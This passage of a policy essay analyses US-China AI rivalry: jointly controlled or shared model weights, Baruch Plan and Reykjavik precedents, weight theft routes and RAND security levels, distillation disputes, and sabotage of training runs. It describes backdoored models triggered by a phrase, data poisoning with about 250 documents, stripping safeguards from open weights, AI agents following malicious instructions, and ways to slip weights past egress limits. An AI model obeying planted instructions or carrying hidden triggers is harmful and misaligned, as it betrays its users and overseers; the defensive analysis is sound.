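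### A copy under joint control

A jointly controlled copy would run only when both states agreed. The weights might sit in encrypted form on servers in a neutral country. The key that decrypts them is a string of ones and zeros, K, and the two states could split it into two strings A and B, such that

K = A ⊕ B.

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings digit by digit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If A is chosen at random, neither string reveals anything about K without the other.

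The rival would gain some use of the model and a veto over how the leader used that copy. Either state could shut the copy down by withholding its string. The weights would be vulnerable when the chips decrypted them for use, because anyone with physical access to the servers could try to copy them then. Chips designed to limit misuse might help, but in 2024 Zelikow and colleagues described work on that idea as being at a very early stage.

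Two countries have shared control of weapons before. In 1958 the United States agreed to place Thor nuclear missiles in Britain under a two-key arrangement, so that neither country could fire them alone, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Such shared control was an exception, even between close allies. In 1950 Truman promised the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would consult Britain before using the bomb unless the United States was under attack, but he refused to put the promise in writing, and his successor, Eisenhower, refused to renew it. The United States accepted a "joint decision" on the use of American bombers based in Britain, but only "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which left it free to act alone in an emergency. The United States is unlikely to give China a firm veto over its AI when it would not give Britain one over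 those bombers.

The larger difference is that anyone who has the weights can copy them without limit. The Americans would have noticed if Britain had secretly removed a Thor, but secretly copying a file leaves the original in place. Joint control of one copy doesn't restrict the others, so the leader would have to put every copy under joint control to give its rival a real veto. Even then, the rival could never be sure that there wasn't another copy.

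### A joint project and the Baruch Plan

In a joint project, the two states would build the next model together. The rival would gain know-how that could outlast any particular model. The leader could withdraw its chips or close a shared site, but the visiting researchers would keep what they had learned. Either state could cheat by running a secret project and sending it the best ideas from the shared one.

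*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), an early and very ambitious scheme of this kind, proposed on behalf of the United States that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and license the rest. The authority would also research atomic explosives itself, because Baruch thought it could detect misuse only if it led the world in atomic knowledge. Nobody else could lawfully do dangerous work, so any other plant that inspectors found doing it would clearly be breaking the rules.

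The Americans would disclose in stages what they knew and stop making bombs once the controls were working. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could use its United Nations veto to block the punishment. Baruch had added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions to an earlier American draft, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The order of these steps was a serious problem because the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up hope of its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviets refused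 to give up their veto, and the Americans would not part with their bombs without adequate controls.

Better terms might not have led to an agreement. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but the Wilson Center cautions that this does not mean he wanted an agreement. A leader offering to share AI today would have the same difficulty telling whether a rival was bargaining in good faith or stalling.

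Chips are scarce and come from few suppliers, somewhat like uranium, so an international authority could try to control them in a similar way. Weights are very different, because a country that took them from a joint AI project could start running them within hours and make as many copies as its chips allowed. By contrast, Baruch thought that a country that seized one of the atomic authority's plants might need a year to make a bomb, or much less if it had prepared in secret, and he presumed that nobody would start a war with only one.

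### Handing over the weights

Transferring the weights gives away the most. The rival could run the model on its own chips, retrain it and study it without permission. The leader could never take the weights back, though it could still withhold its training code, future models and chips. If it also handed over its code and methods, the rival could build successors to the model as fast as its chips allowed.

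China might promise to keep the model out of its armed forces, but the United States would struggle to detect the weights on Chinese military servers. The United States could cheat too, by handing over a model that it had already surpassed or one that it had secretly trained to misbehave on seeing a particular phrase. Chinese engineers would know about both tricks, so they might be reluctant to rely on an American model for anything important. They might ask for the training code and data to build the model themselves, but sharing those would give away much more than sharing the weights.

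Mikhail Gorbachev was just as suspicious of Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defence. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a research programme on ways to shoot down ballistic missiles. Gorbachev feared that the Americans might strike first and then use their defences to stop Soviet retaliation. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan offered a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as part of eliminating ballistic missiles, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

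Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. Handing over advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and would not happen. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained. He had not found the offer credible at their Geneva summit a year earlier either, according to the Nuclear Museum.

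A Chinese leader could give much the same answer today. A country that restricts sales of its best chips would have trouble persuading China that it meant to share AGI. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) mentions an exception to these restrictions, Trump's agreement to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips in return for a cut of the proceeds. An important difference is that Reagan was promising to share a system nobody had built, so Gorbachev had only Reagan's word. The United States could hand over a finished AI model in a day, and Chinese engineers could test it as soon as it arrived.

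The main argument against handing over weights is that it can't be undone, whereas a government that holds back can still share more later. That is a good reason to wait, unless the rival is likely to attack in the meantime. The leader also loses its leverage once it hands over the weights. To keep some, it could borrow Baruch's idea of stages and share older models first, asking for inspections at each step. This would work only as long as the rival still wanted the next model and believed it would get it.

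The rival might also use the model against the leader, for instance to find weaknesses in the leader's computer networks. Sharing would also give criminals and other governments a second place to steal the weights from. If each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. The risk would be higher if the rival guarded the weights less carefully than the leader did.

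All these objections are much stronger for a model that could give its owner a decisive advantage than for one that China would match in a few months anyway. Unfortunately, models of the first kind are also the most likely to provoke an attack.

### Open-weight release

A company that publishes a model's weights shares them with every rival without negotiating anything in return. Chinese companies do this routinely. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of strong models: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. They release systems with open weights and sell hosted access at prices meant to undercut American companies. In February 2026, for example, Zhipu released GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters and works with Huawei chips.

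The United States can therefore study many of China's best models without stealing them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It can also learn something about Chinese progress from the releases, though a company could keep a better model to itself. But China might well stop publishing its best models if they moved ahead of American ones, so the releases don't show that it would share a decisive lead. Publishing now attracts users abroad and gives the United States little that it lacks, because the models trail the American frontier by about six months.

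Users of open-weight models can also remove the models' safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Zelikow and colleagues consider it obvious that malicious users will remove protections, retrain models on harmful data and ignore the licence terms. With a hosted model, the company can try to spot such misuse. A rival state that received weights under a treaty could remove the safeguards just as easily.

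In 2026 American analysts were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. CNAS argues that Washington should judge these models by what they can do, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better. It also worries that other countries' dependence on Chinese models will give Beijing leverage. It cites government tests in which AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI published those tests in September 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

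*Red Lines* makes fairly mild recommendations, mostly about testing and warnings. One is to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments, each weeks or months after the model came out. A later CNAS commentary has a more forceful title, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, and CNAS summarises it as a call to "go on offense" against Chinese developers.

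The case for restricting Chinese models in sensitive places is much stronger than the case for a general ban. Restrictions could keep the models out of government offices, power companies and other places where a hidden flaw could do great harm. Neither restrictions nor a ban could delete the copies people have already downloaded, and criminals would ignore both. A ban would also deprive American businesses and researchers of cheap models.

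### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted those with openly published weights. An American company could therefore have published its model's weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese army, but would have needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a customer in China.

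In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It did not announce a replacement for the control on weights that year. Other export rules still applied, such as those against helping foreign weapons programmes. In September 2026, CNAS described major decisions looming on China's access to chips and chipmaking technology and on Chinese open-weight models. It did not list controls on American weights among them.

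A new licensing rule would stop a company from selling its weights to China without permission, but the government could still grant a licence if the president wanted to share them. The American government owned the atomic bomb in 1945, whereas private companies own today's leading American models. The government would therefore have to persuade, pay or compel a company to provide its weights before it could offer them to Beijing.

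## Stealing weights and code

A capable state could probably steal a frontier American model today if it made the theft a top priority, though no such theft has been publicly confirmed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on the subject, concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. RAND consulted just over thirty experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials.

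A thief needs the weights, the chips to run them, and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. RAND thinks it might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and attackers have already used the great majority of them against real organisations. Most involve insiders, intrusion, suppliers and hardware, or physical access.

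A spy agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. *America's Endangered AI* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) cites press reports that Chinese and Russian agencies have blackmailed technology workers and started romances with them, some of which led to marriage and children. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

Outside intruders can exploit flaws in software, use stolen passwords, or find a spare copy of the weights that the company guards less carefully. States have an advantage because they keep stocks of flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Finding a flaw is expensive, but using it against another target takes little extra work.

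AI companies also depend on software, equipment and contractors that they do not fully control, and a state could compromise any of these. Even untouched hardware leaks some information through its power use and electromagnetic emissions. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an attack that revealed the architecture of a small model from power use alone. Recovering the weights of a frontier model would be much harder.

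Physical access ranges from a covert visit to an armed raid. A company has much less protection against the government of the country that hosts its servers, which matters because American firms are building more data centres abroad.

The company has to guard all of these routes. Suppose a state tries four independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If the company closed one route, the chance would fall only to 49 percent.

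### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. AI companies and their critics still use these levels to describe how secure a company is.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers | None specified |
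| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The best state hackers on top-priority operations | The few operations that matter most to the strongest states | 8 |

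Even the higher security levels leave some risk. An SL4 system can likely defeat most operations in its class, and RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" defeat most operations in its own class.

The layers are there in case some of them fail. An intruder with an even chance of getting through each independent layer would get through two layers one time in four and eight layers one time in 256. The real odds will be worse for the defender, because a trusted employee may be able to bypass several layers at once.

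Each level is more disruptive than the last. SL2 mostly means doing ordinary security well. At SL3 the company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes them work through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware limits on outgoing data and protection for the weights while the chips are using them. At SL5 the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that the measures needed against the most capable states might take about five years to develop.

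The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough to keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers on a top-priority job. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. So even after a company has done the extensive work needed to reach SL4, nobody can be sure how well its defences would hold up.

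### How secure the companies are in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, estimates that the leading American companies are at about SL3, two levels below what they would need against a rival state's best effort. It notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures that approach SL4. A year earlier, Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security* that most companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few more advanced and some much worse. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group that is trying to make SL5 possible within three years. IAPS's *After Mythos* also considers most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

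These are informed guesses, and outsiders have little to check them against. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits.

Anthropic has published more about its security than most companies. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic adopted a new security standard in May 2025, partly to protect its weights from theft. "Level 3" refers to Anthropic's own scale, which differs from RAND's. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy names SL4 and recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. But Anthropic writes in its safety roadmap that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness, including against theft. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's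 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computers.

Other companies have been less ambitious. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier comparison of their plans, found that Google DeepMind planned to go no further than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. Starting work on SL4 only once AI is that capable would be rather late.

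Ordinary security lapses also continue. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The next month an outsider told the company that contractors were misusing its models. A few had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They did not take any weights. Stealing weights is much harder than misusing an account, but a spy agency would also put far more effort into it than these contractors did.

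### Slowing the weights down

The sheer size of the weights helps the defender. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the time needed to send it is that number divided by the speed of the connection:

- At one gigabit a second, it takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At one megabit a second, it takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A company that limits outgoing data to the lower speed has 93 days to notice the theft. If it has a 2 percent chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a 15 percent chance (0.98⁹³) of finishing undetected. At the higher speed, the thief would almost certainly finish. The delay also makes the stolen model less valuable, since a model that was new when the copying began would be three months old when it ended, which is half the gap for a state that is six months behind.

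Thieves could get around the limit. They could compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which loses some quality but cuts the transfer time to about 46 days. They could also send the data through several connections at once, or carry it out on a hard drive, which a network limit doesn't prevent.

The limit is hardest to apply to a model with many users, because its answers have to be sent out. A company that sends its customers a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, would be sending 32 megabits a second. A thief who could disguise stolen data as one percent of this traffic would need about 290 days to steal a terabyte, or 29 days at ten percent.

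RAND reports that its experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each view may be right for different computers, since a strict limit seems practical for a research cluster that holds an unreleased model, but much less so for servers that answer millions of customers. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limits through its network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. An intruder who gained control of the network might be able to lift the limits.

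### Known leaks and thefts

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked by 2024. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Both leaks apparently came from people who had permission to use the files.

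Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how its AI systems were designed, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions. According to press reports in 2024, the hacker read employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

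The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is much better documented because it went to trial. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about AI. *America's Endangered AI* says he took more than 2,000 pages, including details of Google's own chips and infrastructure. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The material he stole covered how to build and run AI computers, and included no model weights.

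### The distillation accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. In 2025 OpenAI had suggested that DeepSeek distilled its models to build R1. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used in training could have included text those models had generated.

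The American government sided with Anthropic. In April the White House said in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that it had information about distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) cites as further evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has identified itself as "Claude". This is suggestive, but a model could also learn to do this from web pages that quote Claude. Records of who opened the accounts and what they asked would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic holds these records and outsiders cannot easily check them.

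Distillation is also a normal technique when the owner agrees to it. Apple, for example, pays Google for permission to distil its Gemini model to improve Siri. The dispute is over permission and fake accounts, so "theft" describes distillation more loosely than it describes copying a secret file.

### What each kind of theft gives the thief

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those its maker withholds from the public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights, but Fable 5 has additional filters to block dangerous requests, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking abilities. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well. The thief could run the model with nobody to monitor the thief's requests or close the account, and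 could retrain it to remove any remaining refusals.

Unreleased models are the most tempting target. They are newer, and some have no safeguards because companies use them for research and testing. The Cipher Brief argues that internal models designed to automate AI research could help Chinese developers build the next generation themselves. It also expects those developers to distil a stolen model into smaller versions that need fewer chips.

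Stolen methods give the thief a better way to build its own models. They take longer to become useful than stolen weights, since the thief has to train a model first, but they can remain useful for several generations. They are also harder to protect. Thiergart points out that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code. At one megabit a second, sending out a terabyte of weights takes three months, but a kilobyte of code takes less than a hundredth of a second, and an engineer could remember it. Far more researchers need to know the methods for their work than need to copy the full weights.

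Distillation gives the thief only a sample of the model's answers. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens. Pre-training uses trillions, so distillation works best for improving a model the thief has already built. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, especially at tasks the examples do not cover. Distillation is also possible only with models the thief can query, and the owner can detect it and close the accounts.

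Distillation can still matter more than stealing weights or code because it is much easier. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation has roughly halved China's lag, it has helped China more than any publicly known theft of files. Queries can also occasionally reveal part of a model's weights. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have extracted chunks of one OpenAI model this way, and that there is no known reliable defence for a deployed model.

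### Gladstone AI's claims

The most alarming account of Chinese espionage is *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI (Harris and Harris, 2025). It says that all of America's frontier AI companies "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party). Harris and Harris also report that insiders told them, during an investigation between 2022 and early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

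The second report draws on more than 100 interviews, including some with AI researchers, former state hackers and special forces personnel. Harris and Harris leave most of these people unnamed and black out parts of the text. That is understandable, since employees may lose their jobs for talking about their company's security, but it means readers cannot check how much any source knew at first hand.

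The claim of penetration is also much weaker than the claim of regular theft. "Penetrated" could mean a single informant with no access to the weights, and it would be surprising if Chinese intelligence had recruited nobody at any of these companies. Harris and Harris support the claim of penetration with public examples, such as Chinese hackers sending deceptive emails to OpenAI employees and stealing a cryptographic key from Microsoft. None of their public examples involves stolen model weights, so the claim of regular theft rests on what insiders told them.

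The distillation campaigns are some evidence against that claim, because DeepSeek and Moonshot would hardly need thousands of fake accounts to query Claude if they had its weights. But a spy agency might keep stolen weights for the military rather than share them with companies. The lack of public reports is also weak evidence, since OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in quiet for more than a year.

Some kind of penetration of the AI companies is very likely, and regular theft of weights is possible but unproven. Arnold warns that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights, but this adds little evidence because it relies on Gladstone's report. Harris and Harris of Gladstone say that most of the companies have improved their security somewhat since the first investigation.

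### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has concentrated on distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill had not become law by July, when the Center for Data Innovation (2026) was urging Congress to fix four shortcomings before advancing it.

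The bill would order the government to assess foreign "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of the attackers, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. It would also authorise sanctions and let the government put attackers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The bill covers only closed models owned by Americans.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but thinks it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition depends heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at will, so Congress would in effect let them decide what counts as an attack.

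The penalties may not deter much. Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and a year later the company released GLM-5, which works with Huawei chips. Being named publicly could drive away some of a Chinese company's foreign customers, but a company that already has trouble buying American chips has less to lose from another restriction. Stealing weights is already a crime, so the bill would do even less to deter a spy agency from doing it.

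### How theft could affect the race

A lagging state that can steal its rival's model has less to fear from falling behind. A stolen copy could improve its prospects as much as a shared one, without any agreement. The lagging state would also have a reason not to bomb the rival's data centres, because it would destroy the source of the next model it could steal.

A single theft does not help for long, however. Suppose China copied the best American model every six months and needed three months to get each copy out at the lower speed. Each model would be three months old when it arrived and nine months old when its replacement arrived, so China would be six months behind on average, which is no better than its current lag. At one gigabit a second, the average would fall to about three months. Chinese engineers would do better if they improved the stolen models or took them before release,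 but they would need to keep their access for years.

Theft also reassures only the lagging state. If the leader doesn't discover the theft, it will still believe it is well ahead. If it does, it may conclude that its six-month lead has vanished and skip safety tests to win it back. The lagging state cannot control whether the leader finds out.

Harris and Harris argue against rushing, since "there is no lead for us to lose" until the companies are secure. They describe a scenario in which China watches an American company approach superintelligence, steals what it needs, sabotages the company, and has its own firms finish the work. If theft is as easy as they think, every dollar spent on going faster also helps China. But they overstate the point, because a thief with far fewer chips could not do as much with the same weights.

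Responding with secrecy has other drawbacks for the leading state. Arnold wants the government to treat the most dangerous models and the methods behind them as state secrets, with audited data centres and security clearances for staff. Thiergart doubts that the usual clearance system could keep up with the industry, and warns that strict separation between teams would make researchers far less productive. The companies also depend heavily on foreign researchers. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI talent is originally from China, AI Frontiers reports, and many of these people might fail an American background check or refuse to take one. A crackdown could push some of them to work for Chinese companies, taking their knowledge with them.

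Better security could also make a frightened rival more dangerous. A state that loses its spies in the leader's companies can no longer steal the model or see how close the leader is to AGI. It may then assume that AGI is imminent and turn to sabotage or force. Leaving the weights exposed would be a poor response to this risk, because criminals and other governments would steal them too. The leader would do better to secure them and find another way to show its rival what it is doing.

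*America's Endangered AI* proposes that Washington declare large-scale theft of AI a strategic attack and threaten to respond with sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, cyberattacks on the thief's infrastructure. The threat might discourage some thefts, but it would also commit the United States to retaliate for something that it and China have done to each other for decades without fighting.

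### Stealing a Chinese AGI

CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal from China, a reversal of the usual roles. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight today. But Beijing would probably keep the weights of an AGI secret.

Stokes's moral argument is that China has stolen from America too, and there is plenty of evidence that it has. *America's Endangered AI* cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. In one, the Chinese company Sinovel stole the software that controlled an American firm's wind turbines and later sold turbines containing it back to the United States. But past thefts do not justify a new one. A better argument is that stealing a model would harm far fewer people than bombing the building that houses it, and would leave China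 with its own copy.

The United States would face fewer legal obstacles to stealing Chinese weights and code than it may seem. No treaty bans espionage in general, though China would certainly treat the theft as a crime. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. Similarly, an American executive order of 2022 allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage.

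The US government could justify stealing an AGI for national defence, but it would be hard to limit the AGI to that purpose. Private companies own most of the chips needed to run it at scale and employ most of the people who could study it. Once OpenAI or Google had the weights, it would be difficult to stop them from using what they learned in their own products.

American theft would also weaken Washington's complaints about Chinese theft. While American models are ahead, the United States has more to lose than China if both sides regard stealing models as fair. This objection would be much weaker if China took the lead, which is the situation Stokes has in mind.

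Stokes says that American intelligence has not been organised for technological espionage in decades. It was once quite good at it. Around 1960, CIA officers secretly took a Soviet Lunik spacecraft from a travelling exhibition overnight, dismantled and photographed it, and returned it before the Soviets noticed. A modern operation would be much larger. AI Frontiers describes the most capable cyber-espionage organisations as having more than 1,000 people and running operations that last for years. An agency that started recruiting Chinese AI researchers only after China had built AGI would probably be too late.

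If the United States managed to steal a Chinese AGI, it would gain more than China would from stealing an American one, because the top American companies have the chips to run far more copies. Chinese leaders know this, so they would have good reason to guard an AGI closely and to use it before the Americans could copy it.

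## Sabotage by computer intrusion and other covert means

An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to damage them. Unlike theft, sabotage slows the victim's project and so gives a lagging state time to catch up. The delay has to be long compared with the gap between the two states, so setting a rival back one week is of little use to a state that is six months behind.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, write that insiders could tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, and that hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. A state that found these methods too weak could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants, though the victim would certainly notice.

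### What a saboteur could aim at

| Target | What the damage might look like | Would the owner notice? | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Crashes, or small errors in the weights | Crashes at once, small errors perhaps never | Minutes or hours for a crash, weeks or months for hidden errors |
| Training data | A weaker model, or one with a hidden flaw | Often not | Until the developer cleans the data and retrains |
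| Chips and their supply | Faulty parts or late deliveries | Faults usually, but delays look like ordinary shortages | Weeks to years |
| Power and cooling | Servers shut down or overheat | At once | Hours if the equipment survives, months if it does not |

Foreign-made parts could give the supplier's government a way into a data centre. Harris and Harris single out baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power and keep working even when the server is switched off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of them, so a spy agency that compromised its products could reach a large share of the world's AI servers. Harris and Harris also report that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. Chinese parts have not necessarily been tampered with, but Harris and Harris doubt that screening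 them would stop a state that controls so much of the supply chain.

China could also do damage by delaying deliveries of generators and transformers, without tampering with the equipment. American buyers would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary shortage. The United States has a similar advantage in chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

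Training data may be the easiest target to reach, because developers collect much of it from the open web. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed as the models grew to 13 billion parameters. But producing gibberish is a much simpler flaw than a rival state would want, and later training might remove it.

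### Recovering from a crash

Large training runs are often interrupted without any sabotage. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips. It still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Developers can limit the lost time by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other data needed to resume training.

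A training run recovers from a crash by loading the last checkpoint and repeating the steps since then (*TierCheck*, 2026). *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on speeding up recovery, simulates two crashes in a small run that saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, one 18 steps after a checkpoint and the other 2,366 steps after. At 2.08 seconds a step, repeating the lost work takes about 37 seconds in the first case and 82 minutes in the second, plus two and a half minutes to restart each time. Larger runs restart more slowly. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, just to reconnect 2,048 chips.

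Engineers measure the overall cost with the effective training time ratio, which *LayerCheck* (2026) defines as

ETTR = t_train / (t_train + t_ckpt + t_recovery).

Crashing a training run reduces the share of time that goes to useful training, as opposed to saving checkpoints or recovering from failures. If a saboteur crashes a run once a day and each crash wastes an hour, that share is 23/24, or about 96 percent, ignoring the time spent saving checkpoints. A 90-day run then takes about 94 days. To double the length of the run, the saboteur would have to crash it every two hours, and the engineers would surely find the cause long before the end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists whether repeated sabotage is viable among its open questions.

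A saboteur would do far more harm by also destroying the checkpoints, since the developer might then have to start again. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends that federal contracts require backups that nobody can alter and tests that an earlier model can be restored.

Broken equipment, such as an electrical transformer, can't be restored from a checkpoint the way a training run can. The head of security at one data centre told Harris and Harris that recovering from the loss of a key component would take at least six months, and perhaps a year. The company could train elsewhere in the meantime if it found spare chips.

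### Errors that nobody notices

Hidden errors can do much more damage than crashes. Faulty chips already cause them by accident when they give wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that this can affect training for an unknown period before any sign appears in the loss, the standard measure of a model's mistakes. In one experiment, several faulty machines made the loss jump. The models recovered from jumps in the middle of training, but a jump near the end left one model with a score of zero on its test.

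Once engineers detect such an error, the remedy can be simple. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters by redoing the latest training step. Detecting the error is harder. The detector described in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71 percent of the faults that researchers inserted into one small model and 63 percent in another, but only 43 and 41 percent of the smallest faults.

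If each small fault had an independent 41 percent chance of detection, ten faults would all escape detection only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.59¹⁰). A careful saboteur might do better by studying the detector and avoiding whatever it looks for. Even an alarm might not expose the saboteur, since engineers would probably blame a bad chip.

If tampering starts on day 20 of a 90-day training run and engineers find it on day 80, they lose 60 days of work, even if they know when it started and have a clean checkpoint from day 20. If they don't know when it started, they may have to begin again. If the flaw is in the data, retraining from a checkpoint on the same data will reproduce it. The developer may also start to doubt its earlier models and experiments, and an army may refuse to use a model that nobody can prove is clean.

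Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that an adversary could cause catastrophic disruption just by degrading an AI system or manipulating its outputs. That is plausible for a system that hospitals or armies already rely on. A model in training is harder to sabotage this way, because developers test it repeatedly and would probably notice damage large enough to make a country lose its lead. The main exception is a hidden trigger, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

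### Stuxnet

The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet changed the speed of the fast-spinning centrifuges so that some broke, and hid the changes from the operators.

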